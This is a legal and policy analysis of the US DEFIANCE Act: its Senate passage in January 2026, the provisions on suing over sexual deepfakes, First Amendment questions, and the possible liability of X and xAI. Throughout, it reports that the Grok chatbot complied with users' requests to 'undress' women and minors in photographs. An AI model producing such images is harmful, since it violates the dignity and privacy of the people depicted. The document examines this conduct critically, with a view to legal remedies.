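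On 11 July, Durbin filed the bill's text as an amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2024). The Senate instead passed the DEFIANCE Act as a separate bill on 23 July, after Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked for unanimous consent to take it up and replace its text with a substitute amendment. This time nobody objected. The exchange takes up a few lines in the Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024), and Schumer mentioned that it was "the deepfakes bill" only after it had passed.

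Nobody explained on the floor that day why Lummis had dropped her objection. The substitute amendment does not prove that the sponsors had rewritten the bill for her, because Durbin had also asked for a substitute in June. A comparison of the draft he filed on 11 July with the text that passed in 2026 shows some later changes:

- The 2024 draft let a victim sue someone who had solicited a forgery. Under the 2026 text, that person must also have received it.
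- The 2026 text adds that the image must falsely represent the person, or the conduct or content that makes it intimate.
- The 2026 text adds that the bill does not change intellectual property law.

The first two changes narrow the bill slightly, but none of the three deals with platforms, which were Lummis's main concern. The sponsors may have made these changes after July 2024. Durbin filed the earlier draft a month after Lummis objected, so it may already have contained changes meant to satisfy her. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who sponsored the House version, told the news outlet NOTUS in January 2026 that work in the Senate had resolved many of the "existing objections", but she did not name them.

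The House received the bill on 24 July 2024 and held it at the desk, according to Open States, a site that tracks legislation. This means the House did not send it to a committee. The House never voted on the bill, which lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Reintroduction and the defense bill of 2025

Durbin and Ocasio-Cortez reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act on 21 May 2025, two days after President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The Senate bill stayed in the Senate Judiciary Committee for almost eight months. The House bill went to the House Judiciary Committee, which had not met to amend and vote on it by the time the Senate passed its bill in January.

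On 9 September, Durbin again tried to attach the bill to the defense bill, his office announced in *Durbin Files NDAA Amendment Based On Bipartisan DEFIANCE Act* (2025). Congress passes a defense authorization bill nearly every year, so senators often use it to carry unrelated proposals that might otherwise never get a vote. They file far more amendments than the Senate considers. Durbin's amendment did not make the DEFIANCE Act law, since he had to bring the bill up separately four months later.

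The September announcement pointed to the general growth of sexual deepfakes and cited a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfake videos were nonconsensual pornography. It did not mention Grok, although the press had reported in May that people on X were using Grok to undress women in photographs.

### Pressure from Congress in January 2026

After Grok's images became an international story, members of Congress began pressing X and the companies that distribute its apps. Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, wrote to the chief executives of Apple and Google. Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores* (2026) dates the letter to 9 January, four days before the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act.

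The senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with the violations. They argued that doing nothing would "make a mockery of your moderation practices", according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Wyden's office. They pointed out that, under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, the companies had quickly removed apps that people could lawfully use to report immigration enforcement. The letter had no legal force, and the senators belonged to the minority party.

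Eight senators, including the Democrats Lisa Blunt Rochester and Adam Schiff, sent another letter to X and other technology companies. Schiff's office announced it on 16 January in *Sen. Schiff Joins Sen. Blunt Rochester, Colleagues to Demand the Removal* (2026), but The National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) dates the letter to 13 January, the day the bill passed. The senators asked specifically about "bikini" and "non-nude" images. Such images probably made up most of what Grok had posted, and the DEFIANCE Act mostly doesn't cover them.

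Two other letters were sent in January, though it is unclear whether they came before or after the bill passed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, and the committee's other Democrats wrote to Musk. Lofgren told NOTUS that she had invited every Republican member to sign and that none did. Klobuchar and two House members, the Democrat Madeleine Dean and the Republican María Elvira Salazar, asked the Justice Department to investigate. *Dean, Klobuchar, and Salazar Demand DOJ Investigation into Grok’s Sexually Explicit AI-Generated* (2026), from Dean's office, cites Genevieve Oh's hourly count and argues that the images may violate the Take It Down Act, which all three lawmakers had helped write.

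Some other Republicans criticized the images. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, reported that Cruz called them unlawful and wrote that X should take them down and add guardrails. Users responded by having Grok make degrading pictures of him. But few Republicans besides Salazar joined the formal demands. The DEFIANCE Act may have been easier for them to accept because its sponsors had always presented it as a way to sue the people who make and share deepfakes, so senators could let it pass without taking a position on Musk.

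Congress was already working on related bills. On 12 January, the day before the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, the House passed three bills on child sexual abuse material and online extortion, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes bill targeting nonconsensual deepfake images* (2026).

### How the bill passed on 13 January

Durbin made his request in person on the Senate floor at the end of a speech. The Congressional Record (2026) shows how the bill then passed:

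1. Durbin asked for unanimous consent to take S. 1837 away from the Judiciary Committee and consider it immediately. The request also set aside Rule XXII, the Senate's rule on ending debate, which can restrict what other business senators take up.
2. Tim Sheehy, the Montana Republican who was presiding, had the clerk read the bill's title. Nobody objected, so the committee lost the bill and the full Senate took it up.
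3. Durbin asked for unanimous consent to consider the bill read a third time and passed. The third reading is the last formal stage before passage and normally ends the opportunity to amend a bill.
4. As part of the same request, he asked the Senate to treat a motion to reconsider as already made and set aside, which stops anyone from reopening the decision later.
5. Sheehy heard no objection and declared the bill passed.

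No senator proposed an amendment, so the Senate passed the text that Durbin had introduced in May 2025. Durbin was the only senator who spoke about the bill. The senators before and after him spoke about fraud in Minnesota and the cost of health insurance, respectively.

The Senate passed the bill without a roll-call vote, so there is no list of the senators who supported it and no way to tell how many were in the room. Durbin said afterward that the Senate had "voted to unanimously pass" the bill, and several news reports also called its passage unanimous, which is accurate only in the sense that nobody objected.

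In 2024, the Senate had taken up the bill by unanimous consent but passed it by voice vote, in which senators call out "aye" or "no" and the clerk records no names. No senator therefore had to go on record for or against the bill in either year.

The lack of an objection still shows that no senator was willing to block the DEFIANCE Act that day. Party leaders normally tell senators about such requests in advance, so an opponent would have had a chance to come to the floor or send a colleague, and Lummis had shown in 2024 that one senator could stop this bill. But it doesn't show that all 100 senators wanted the bill, because a senator with doubts may decide that blocking it is not worth a public fight.

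### What Durbin said about Grok

Two of the about 30 paragraphs in Durbin's speech were about Grok. He began by talking about how rarely the two parties agree and how phones and social media harm children, and he described a student who killed himself after 19 hours of contact with someone or something online. He then introduced the bill, thanked Graham and Ocasio-Cortez, and described the Take It Down Act as the law the bill would build on.

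Durbin said that X users could ask Grok to undress women and underage girls in photographs and that it complied. He said X "still has not prevented Grok from creating these exploitative images", even after press reports about them. He also accused the company of not responding and of leaving the images online.

Tests of Grok's app and website later that month confirmed the main accusation. But Durbin was wrong to say that X had not responded at all. X had already limited the @Grok account's images to paying subscribers and taken down some of the pictures.

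Durbin then said that the bill was critical because victims could sue X for damages if it was guilty of "such reckless misconduct". In 2024 he had told Lummis that the bill created no liability for technology platforms. He did not explain the difference, and the bill as passed neither names nor exempts platforms.

Durbin also said, mistakenly, that the House had passed Ocasio-Cortez's version, describing it as bipartisan "as it passed the House of Representatives". Roll Call reported the same day that the bill was still in the House Judiciary Committee. Durbin evidently knew this, because elsewhere in the speech he urged the House to take up the bill quickly.

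He also said that victims had no civil remedy, which was roughly true of federal law but ignored the states.

### The other evidence in the speech

Most of Durbin's evidence was not about Grok, and he had already used much of it in a June 2024 speech. In both speeches he described a high school in McHenry County, Illinois, where at least 22 students learned in March 2024 that sexual deepfakes of them were circulating online. Someone had made one from a photograph of two girls at their prom. Both times he also quoted Ocasio-Cortez, a victim of sexual deepfakes, on the shock of seeing images of yourself "that someone could think are real".

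Two of Durbin's statistics were also old. He said in 2026 that the number of nonconsensual pornographic deepfake videos online had risen 900% since 2019 and that people had viewed them almost 4 billion times. In June 2024 he had given the same number of views and credited one researcher with finding a ninefold increase over the previous five years, although a 900% increase is strictly tenfold. Research he was already quoting in June 2024 cannot include anything Grok made.

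Durbin cited a survey in which 85% of Republicans and Democrats supported "this measure". He did not name the survey, and from the way he introduced it, the question may have been about prohibiting sexual deepfakes in general rather than creating a new right to sue.

Durbin said that, according to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the number of AI-generated child sexual abuse images had risen from 5,000 in 2023 to more than 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The numbers do come from NCMEC, but they are counts of reports, not images, and most of the reports in the larger figure were not about AI-generated material.

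NCMEC receives these reports from technology companies and the public through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. The New York Times published the figure of 485,000 for the first half of 2025 that July. According to a correction the next day, quoted by Techdirt, the figure also included attempts to create such material. NCMEC later gave a lower figure of 440,419 for the same six months in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). It is unclear why the two differ.

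About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon. After Bloomberg investigated these reports, Pfefferkorn explained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data for matches with known abuse images of real children. Amazon reported every match under the heading "Generative AI", but told Bloomberg that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner to flag even doubtful matches, which produced many false alarms, so some of the files were not CSAM.

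Without Amazon's reports, about 105,000 remain for the half-year. This number can't be converted into a count of images, because some reports concerned attempts and a single report can include several files. NCMEC's own count of files gives a better idea of the scale. Its staff classified about 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated from 2023 through 2025, roughly a third of the number Durbin gave for six months.

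Durbin could not have known about Amazon's scans, because Bloomberg published its investigation in late January, after his speech. Like many journalists before him, he also mistakenly called the figures images. That error was avoidable, because NCMEC and The New York Times had both described them as reports.

Pfefferkorn's conclusion that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM now looks too strong. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million AI-related reports for the whole year, of which Amazon submitted 1.1 million. The other 400,000 or so are about six times the total for 2024, and more than 182,000 of them involved people possessing such material, making it or trying to make it. Durbin was therefore right that the problem was growing fast, but his figure greatly exaggerated it and covered a period that ended six months before the Grok scandal.

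### Did Grok cause the Senate to act?

Bloomberg Law's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported that the Senate had passed the bill "in response to a widening uproar" over images on X. That could mean the uproar over Grok led to the bill being written, determined when it passed, or changed the votes of senators who would otherwise have opposed it. The evidence for each of these claims is very different.

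Grok did not lead to the bill. The Senate passed the version introduced in May 2025, seven months before the scandal, and its main provisions were already in the July 2024 draft. The opening section, in which Congress explains why the law is necessary, is nearly identical in both versions. It describes "hundreds of apps" that can make forgeries but doesn't mention Grok or X, and the Senate did not update it in January 2026. If any single episode prompted the bill, it was the spread of the Taylor Swift deepfakes days before Durbin first introduced it.

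Grok probably affected the bill's timing. On the morning of 13 January, Durbin told Axios that nonconsensual imagery had "exploded on X with Grok" in the previous few weeks and that it was time to "send a clear message" (*Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill*). The bill had been in committee since May, and he brought it to the floor 11 days after Reuters reported on the flood of images. A request for unanimous consent takes a few minutes and needs no committee hearing, so a sponsor can easily time one to the news.

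Durbin had reasons besides Grok to act at the start of 2026. He hoped the Take It Down Act's passage would give his bill more momentum, according to The Washington Times (2026). His office's *Durbin Successfully Passes Bill To Combat Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfake Images* listed that law and favorable polling alongside Grok as signs of momentum. His two attempts to use the defense bill also show that he was looking for an opportunity well before the scandal.

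These other reasons explain why Durbin wanted the bill to pass, but not why he chose that week. The Grok scandal does explain the timing, and he cited it as a reason himself. His statement is not conclusive, because politicians like to connect their bills to the news. The scandal most likely led him to make a request sooner than he already intended to, and without it he might well have made the same request a few weeks or months later.

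There is little evidence that Grok increased support for the bill in the Senate. The eight cosponsors Roll Call listed on the day the bill passed were the same eight that Durbin's office listed as original cosponsors: the Republicans Graham, Hawley and Mike Lee, the Democrats Schumer, Klobuchar, Martin Heinrich and Peter Welch, and the independent Angus King. Apparently no senator had signed on because of the scandal. The bill also did not need new supporters, because passing by unanimous consent requires only that no senator object, and none had objected in 2024.

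Two of the Republican cosponsors were also reluctant to connect the issue to Musk's company when NOTUS interviewed them in late January. Asked whether xAI and Grok should face consequences, Hawley answered, "Well, probably not," and said he knew of no federal law they were breaking. Graham declined to answer questions about Grok's images.

The Grok scandal could still have discouraged senators from objecting. Lummis objected in June 2024, more than four months after the Swift images were in the news. A senator who did the same on 13 January 2026 would have been blocking help for deepfake victims during an international scandal. This could have mattered most to senators who joined after the 2024 elections and had never had the chance to object to the bill. But no senator is known to have held back for that reason, and the idea can't be tested because there was no recorded vote or debate.

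The clearest change was in how Durbin presented the bill. In 2024 he defended it by insisting that technology platforms would not be liable, but in 2026 he promoted it as a way to hold X accountable. Laurel Lee, the Florida Republican who leads the House version with Ocasio-Cortez, kept to the earlier description. She told NOTUS that what AI companies should do about content on their platforms was a real issue, "but that's not what this bill is about".

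## What the DEFIANCE Act would let a victim do

The DEFIANCE Act would let a person shown in a realistic sexual deepfake sue whoever made it, shared it or asked for it, usually for $150,000. The bill would not cover most of Grok's bikini pictures, because an image generally has to show nudity, sexual fluids or a sex act. The bill amends 15 U.S.C. 6851, the 2022 statute on real intimate images, and keeps the right to sue over those.

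### What a plaintiff would have to prove

Under the text printed in the Congressional Record, a plaintiff would have to prove five things:

1. She is an identifiable person shown in the image.
2. The image is an intimate digital forgery, the bill's term for the deepfakes it covers.
3. The defendant knowingly made, held, shared or requested it in one of the ways the bill lists.
4. She did not consent to what the defendant did.
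5. The defendant knew that she had not consented, or recklessly disregarded whether she had.

As in most civil cases, she would only have to show that each of these is more likely true than not. The conduct must also involve interstate or foreign commerce, and using the internet normally meets that requirement.

A person is identifiable if viewers can recognize her face, her likeness or a feature such as a birthmark, or can work out who she is from information displayed with the image. The @Grok account posted its edits under the original photo, next to the name of the account that had shared the photo. Many victims could therefore be identifiable even if the edit hid their faces.

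The DEFIANCE Act defines an intimate digital forgery as an intimate image made or altered with software that falsely depicts either the person or the intimate content. A nudified photograph qualifies on the second ground because it adds fake nudity to a picture of a real face. This wording would largely remove the doubt about whether a victim can sue when the naked body in the picture is not hers.

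The forgery must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person, looking at the whole image, could not tell it from an authentic picture of her. A cartoon would fail this test, and so might a picture with an obvious error, such as an extra hand. It should not matter whether an expert could detect the forgery with special software, because the test depends on an ordinary viewer. Grok Imagine's close likenesses would make the test easier for a plaintiff to meet.

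A defendant could not escape liability by labeling the image as fake or by arguing that the context made this clear. The rule would matter a great deal on X, where the request to Grok usually appeared right above the picture, because a defendant could otherwise argue that anyone who read the thread knew the picture was fake. The reason for the rule, according to the bill's findings, is that a label does not reduce the harm to the person shown.

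The bill covers four kinds of conduct:

- producing or possessing a forgery with intent to disclose it;
- disclosing it, which includes publishing it, sending it to someone or making it accessible;
- soliciting and receiving it;
- producing it without any intent to disclose it, if the defendant knew that this had harmed the victim or was reasonably likely to, or recklessly disregarded the harm.

A stranger who asked @Grok for a picture and got it in a public reply most clearly solicited and received it. Whether he or xAI "produced" it matters more in a suit against the company. Anyone who reposted the picture disclosed it. People who only looked at it, or saved a copy without planning to share it, would not be liable.

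The bill could also apply to someone who uses Grok's app to make a nude picture of a woman and shows it to nobody, which is not an offense under the Take It Down Act. If asking a chatbot for a picture counts as soliciting it, she would not need to prove anything about harm. The user would probably argue that people can only solicit something from another person. If a court agreed, she would have to show that he knew making the picture was likely to harm her, or recklessly ignored that risk. That would be difficult if no one else had seen the picture, and she would first have to find out that it existed.

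The Sexual Violence Prevention Association, which supports the DEFIANCE Act, complained that the Take It Down Act "is not doing enough to cover this" (Axios, *Grok deepfakes accelerate Hill action*, 2026). The DEFIANCE Act would address only part of that complaint because, although it covers more kinds of conduct, it relies on the same basic definition of an intimate image.

Consent means an affirmative, conscious, competent and voluntary authorization, free from force, fraud, misrepresentation and coercion. Posting a holiday photo on X does not authorize anyone to make a nude version of it. Agreeing to the creation of a forgery also does not establish consent to its disclosure. If an adult-content creator had Grok sexualize her own picture and sent the result to one customer, that would not by itself show that she had agreed to let him post it.

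Most strangers who made requests under women's photos would struggle to claim they thought the women had agreed. The claim would be even weaker from those who kept asking after reading Julie Yukari's or Ashley St. Clair's public objections. Someone who only reposted a picture might more plausibly say he believed the woman had requested it herself, since some adult-content creators did ask Grok to edit their own photos.

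The bill keeps the exceptions in the 2022 statute. According to the U.S. Code, they protect good-faith disclosures to the police, in court, for medical purposes, or to report or investigate unlawful content. They also protect disclosures meant to help the person shown, disclosures on matters of public concern or public interest, and most commercial pornography. A researcher who reports Grok's images to the authorities in good faith would therefore be protected.

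### What a plaintiff could win

A successful plaintiff could recover either a fixed $150,000 or her actual losses, plus reasonable legal costs. The fixed sum would rise to $250,000 if the defendant acted in connection with actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of her, or if his conduct directly caused someone else to commit or attempt one of these acts.

The bill sets exact amounts for these damages. Aikey (2026), in an article for the University of Cincinnati Law Review, instead describes them as "up to" the two amounts, and a lawyer's column in Bloomberg Law, *Paris Hilton Is the Legal Voice We Need for Deepfake Concerns*, calls $150,000 the minimum. The bill does not specify whether a plaintiff could collect once or several times from a defendant who made several pictures of her. It also does not define harassment, so courts would have to decide whether the higher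 amount applies to a man who repeatedly asked Grok to sexualize the same woman's photos.

Fixed damages help victims whose losses are real but hard to price. Veridian Legal, a law firm that represents such clients, points out in *15 U.S. Code § 6851* that a plaintiff who does not have to prove her losses may not have to disclose her mental health records either. The current statute lets plaintiffs choose fixed damages instead of actual damages. One plaintiff gave up any claim to actual damages in a case about a private video posted on Facebook, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama tried without a jury in April 2025.

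A plaintiff who chose actual damages could also claim the defendant's profits. The plaintiff would have to prove only the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant would have to prove expenses and any income from other sources. A claim to profits would be more useful against a nudification business than against a stranger who used Grok for free.

The judge could also award punitive damages, which the 2022 statute does not mention. The judge could order the defendant to stop displaying an image and to delete or destroy it, before trial if necessary. The order would apply to the defendant and would not remove copies that other people had saved. For a picture still on X, a removal request under the Take It Down Act would normally be faster.

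Suing over a sexual deepfake can draw more attention to it, so the bill would let the judge allow the plaintiff to use a pseudonym, have her personal details removed from public filings, and keep the image in the court's custody. Aikey writes that the bill would allow all plaintiffs to use pseudonyms, but the bill leaves that decision to the judge.

A victim would have ten years to sue from the day she reasonably discovered the violation or turned 18, whichever came later. A girl who found a forgery of herself at 13 could sue until she turned 28, or her guardian could sue for her earlier. A plaintiff who had already won a judgment under 18 U.S.C. 2255, the federal damages law for sexually exploited children, could not collect again from the same defendant for the same conduct and image.

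The long deadline would probably not help people Grok's users targeted in January 2026. The bill does not address conduct before it becomes law, and US courts generally presume that a new liability does not apply to past conduct. A victim could sue if someone shared an old picture again after the bill took effect. She could also argue that the 2022 statute already covered forgeries, which is the question the bill is supposed to settle.

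### Which of Grok's images would qualify

The bill uses the 2022 statute's definition of an "intimate visual depiction", with one correction. In the current statute, sexually explicit conduct appears under the heading of sexual fluids, apparently by mistake. U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, the version that the Senate passed, makes it a separate category. An image would then be intimate if it showed any of the following:

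- a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or an uncovered female nipple after puberty;
- sexual fluids on a person's body or coming from it;
- a person engaging in sexually explicit conduct.

The statute uses the definition of sexually explicit conduct from federal child exploitation law. That definition covers real or simulated sexual intercourse, bestiality, masturbation, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and the "lascivious exhibition" of the anus, genitals or pubic area.

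An ordinary bikini picture shows none of these things. Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), discussed the same definition in CyberScoop's *Elon Musk is playing with fire*, an article about Grok and the Take It Down Act. He said that a picture of a nude person may be an intimate visual depiction, but one of someone in a bikini may not be. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which supports the DEFIANCE Act, accepted in *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions* that "certain bikini pictures would arguably not be considered sexually explicit".

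CyberScoop suggested that women whom Grok had depicted in bikinis could instead rely on the Take It Down Act's ban on digital forgeries, but that ban also covers only intimate images.

Some swimwear pictures might still qualify. Salon (2026) reported that Grok would not show people naked but would show women wearing only string or dental floss, which could easily leave a listed body part uncovered. A plaintiff could also argue that "lascivious exhibition", which is not limited by the word "uncovered", includes a picture posed to draw attention to her barely covered pubic area. The defendant would reply that Congress limited the nudity category to uncovered body parts and that this reading would make the limit pointless. The plaintiff's argument might succeed for an extreme pose, but it is weak for a picture of a woman standing in a bikini.

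Pictures of people in transparent clothing are the hardest to classify, and Grok's users often asked for them. A plaintiff would argue that a body part visible through fabric is uncovered. The defendant would argue that Congress wrote "uncovered", not "visible", and that the person is wearing clothes. Both readings are reasonable, but the plaintiff's seems closer to the statute's purpose, because the picture reveals the same body parts with or without the fabric. The answer would still depend on how much the picture showed. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, told The Spokesman-Review that fuzzy definitions in this area leave many questions unanswered.

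**Nudity.** A realistic picture of an identifiable woman with her breasts or genitals exposed would qualify. The topless videos of Taylor Swift that RAINN cited in its warning about Grok Imagine are the kind of content the bill covers. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* likewise describes the earlier bill as applying to forgeries that show the victim nude. The bill's list of body parts does not include buttocks, so a nude picture of someone from behind might not qualify.

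Lawyers are more cautious about how prosecutors could use the same definition. Molander's *Undressing the Law* quotes the law professor Alexandra Yelderman as saying only that AI-generated nude images "might run afoul" of the Take It Down Act. Prosecutors must prove more under that Act than a plaintiff would under the DEFIANCE Act, including that the publisher caused or intended harm.

Images showing simulated sexual fluids can qualify under the act even if the person is fully dressed. In June 2025, users had Grok edit women's selfies to add what looked like semen to their faces. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* reported that one screenshot of such an edit had been viewed 25 million times. Franks, who drafted model laws on intimate images, told the site that she had insisted on including sexual fluids because this kind of abuse was so common and often involved no nudity.

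The statute covers fluids on "any part of the body", although CyberScoop's summary of the definition mentions them only on uncovered genitals. A defendant could still argue that he had asked for a harmless substance and that the picture showed nothing else. That argument is weak if an ordinary viewer would take the substance for semen, because the definition depends on what the image depicts, not on how the user described it.

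Assuming that the picture is realistic and the person identifiable, the likely results are as follows:

| Kind of image | Relevant part of the definition | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bikini | None, unless the pose or activity is sexually explicit | Usually not |
| Transparent clothing | Uncovered body parts | Uncertain, even if a listed part is visible |
| Nudity | Uncovered body parts | Yes, if a listed part is visible |
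| Simulated sexual fluids | Sexual fluids on the body | Probably, even if the person is dressed |

Users typically asked @Grok for bikini edits, so most of the sexualized images it posted would probably fall outside the bill. Nobody can calculate from the published counts what share would qualify, but the number could still be large. If only 1% of the 1.8 million images estimated by the New York Times qualified, that would be 18,000.

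The bill would probably cover a larger share of what people made in Grok's app and on its website, where AI Forensics found much more explicit material. It would not cover pictures of invented people.

A woman whom Grok depicted in an ordinary bikini would have to rely on other laws. Franks mentioned two state-law claims against the user, one for intentionally causing emotional distress and one for misusing the woman's image. The DEFIANCE Act would leave such claims in place, and states could still pass laws that protect victims at least as well.

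### Finding the defendant and collecting the money

To sue the person who requested a picture, a victim has to find out who he is. Grok's public replies make this slightly easier than usual. In an interview for *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford said she was surprised that people made these requests with their usernames attached. A victim who saw the thread would at least know which account made the request, but she would have to save the evidence quickly because many of the requests soon disappeared from X.

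Usernames are often not real names, but a victim who had filed suit could subpoena X and an internet provider for information about the account. Aikey warns that this may not be enough, because the account may trace back only to a public Wi-Fi network or an internet address in another country. Identifying the user often depends on luck. Victims might then pay for litigation that never identifies a defendant, which could discourage others from suing.

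X's decision to limit @Grok's images to paying subscribers could help a victim find out whom to sue, because a payment record may lead to a real person. But the limit did not apply to Grok's website, which did not require an account. A subpoena to xAI about an image made there might produce little more than an IP address.

Aikey suggests two changes that would make it easier to identify who made an image. Congress could require AI companies to embed hidden data linking each picture to the account that made it, and courts could order the companies to reveal the link. Congress could also require users to verify their identity before using tools that make highly realistic images, especially sexual ones. Either change would help with a service such as Grok, which runs on its owner's computers, but would do little about image generators that people download and modify themselves. Hidden data can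 also disappear when someone takes a screenshot.

The defendant may also be unable to pay. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers targeting classmates. Aikey cites a 2024 CDT survey in which 15% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected to their school. A court could order a 16-year-old to pay $150,000, but he probably doesn't have it, and state law determines whether his parents would have to pay. An order to delete the pictures might help the victim more than damages would.

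The bill would also let a winning plaintiff recover legal fees from the defendant, but that doesn't help if he has no money or she never finds him. Lawyers who work for a share of the damages would have little reason to take such a case. The remedy would be most useful against defendants who can be identified and can pay, such as an employed former partner or a company that sells nudification services.

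Suing can be a burden even for a victim with a good case. Spitfire News reported that a well-known deepfake victim's lawyer had advised her against taking action because it would be expensive, slow and unpleasant, and would draw attention to the material. Franks said in the same article that a victim who fights publicly may become known for the images "maybe for the rest of your life". Both were talking about existing law. The DEFIANCE Act's pseudonyms and fixed damages could reduce the publicity and how much private information a victim has to reveal, but they would not make a lawsuit quick.

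There are still good reasons to give victims their own right to sue. The Bloomberg Law column argues that it lets them control the process instead of depending on overburdened prosecutors. Pfefferkorn's account supports this. She told Hendrix that the government had moved many investigators and prosecutors from child exploitation cases to immigration enforcement, and that technology companies were seeing less follow-up on their reports.

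The bill might also deter some people who would never end up in court. The American Association of University Women (AAUW, 2026) gave deterrence as one reason for supporting it, along with a consistent minimum of protection in every state. Deterrence is plausible for someone who uses an account in his own name and has savings to lose, but much weaker for an anonymous user in another country.

### Free speech

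Because the bill would punish people for images based on what those images show, it has to comply with the First Amendment. The strongest published case that it does comes from CDT, which often opposes restrictions on online speech. Its *DEFIANCE Act Endorsement Letter* (2024), by Jain and Becca Branum, acknowledges that many nonconsensual intimate images are not legally obscene, so the Constitution may protect them. Courts presume that a law restricting such speech because of its content is invalid unless the government shows that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so.

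CDT argued that the bill would probably pass this test. It considered the interest compelling because the images can cause severe and lasting harm, and because victims who fear further abuse often stop speaking in public. It considered the bill narrow because a defendant has to act knowingly, while either knowing about or recklessly disregarding the lack of consent. CDT cited *Counterman v. Colorado*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2023 that recklessness was enough to punish someone for threats. It also pointed to the bill's exceptions, such as one for disclosures made to help the victim.

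Court decisions about children offer some support. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that the Supreme Court has protected entirely computer-generated sexual images of children that are not obscene. Federal appeals courts have generally refused to extend that protection to altered images of real, identifiable children, because the child suffers psychological harm and a loss of privacy even without physical abuse. Adults suffer the same harms, but courts allow much stricter limits on sexual images of children, so these decisions do not settle the question for the DEFIANCE Act.

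The rule on labels is more open to challenge. A satirist who made a realistic nude picture of a politician and clearly marked it as fake could still face a suit, even though it deceived nobody. He could rely on the exception for matters of public concern, but the bill does not explain how far that exception goes. Supporters can reply that the harm comes from humiliation and not just from deception. That argument is convincing when a private person's classmates or followers see the picture, but less so when the picture mocks a politician over a public issue.

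Liability for making a picture that nobody else sees may be even harder to defend, since the harms CDT described come mostly from other people seeing the image. CDT's letter was about the June 2024 version, and its summary mentions producing an image only when the producer intends to disclose it. The current bill's requirement that harm be likely makes this liability easier to justify. If a court struck it down anyway, the rest of the bill would survive, because the bill provides that each part can stand without the others.

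The free-speech objections to other deepfake laws mostly do not apply to the DEFIANCE Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the Take It Down Act's removal system, which it considers a threat to free expression, privacy and due process. It also opposes giving people a property right in digital "replicas" of themselves, and prefers that Congress build on existing laws against nonconsensual intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act builds on an existing law and creates neither a removal system nor a property right, but EFF's criticism of the other measures is not an endorsement of this bill.

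Feldman (2026), in *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime*, argued that Congress should go further and ban using anyone's photograph to create a fake image intended to depict that person, and that it could do so without violating the First Amendment. Such a law would cover the bikini edits that the DEFIANCE Act leaves out. But it could also cover a harmless joke or a political cartoon made from a real photo, so it would need much broader exceptions to survive the kind of review that CDT described.

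Fight for the Future, another digital rights group, supports the bill because it is limited. Its recent campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, argues that the bill's specificity protects online speech from censorship. In its original endorsement, Fight for the Future (2024) praised the bill for leaving Section 230 alone. The group contrasted it with SESTA/FOSTA, a 2018 law that weakened Section 230 for content related to sex trafficking and that the group says did more harm than good. Leaving Section 230 alone gives platforms less reason to delete lawful posts out of fear of lawsuits, but a victim who sued X would still have to overcome the same Section 230 defense as before.

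## Whether X and xAI can be held liable in the United States

When Durbin asked the Senate to pass the DEFIANCE Act, he said X could be "held civilly liable for the damages" if it was guilty of reckless misconduct, according to the Congressional Record. Laurel Lee, the Republican co-lead of the House version, said later that month that the bill was not about what AI companies should do. Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes* said the bill would let victims sue the people who "create and host" deepfakes, although the bill has no separate rule for hosts.

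The bill allows a suit against "any person", a term that normally includes companies in federal statutes. A victim could therefore sue X Corp. or xAI. To win, she would have to overcome Section 230 and prove that the company acted knowingly. The bill is not yet law, so courts cannot decide either point under it. But victims, two states and a city have sued under existing laws, and those cases raise some of the same questions.

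### Does a company "knowingly" make what its model makes?

Durbin's phrase "reckless misconduct" blurs a distinction in the bill. A defendant can be liable if he recklessly ignored whether the person shown had consented, but only if he knowingly produced, disclosed or solicited the forgery. Carelessly releasing a tool that can generate fake nude images of people does not by itself mean that a company knowingly produced one.

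xAI would probably deny that it produced the picture at all, since the user chose the photo and wrote the request, and software did the rest automatically. Copyright law offers some support. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court considered a cable company whose customers recorded programs on the company's own servers. It held that the customers had made the copies, not the company.

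But unlike a recorder, which copies something that already exists, Grok invents the naked body. The user supplies a photo and a sentence, and xAI's model, running on computers xAI controls, determines what the picture looks like. The bill also has a separate category for someone who "solicited and received" a forgery, which fits the user better than "produced". If the user solicited the picture, someone else presumably produced it. The victim has the better argument on this point, though a court might hesitate because Congress seems to have had human producers in mind.

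Disclosure is easier to show when the company's own @Grok account posted a picture than when Grok's app returned it only to the user who asked for it.

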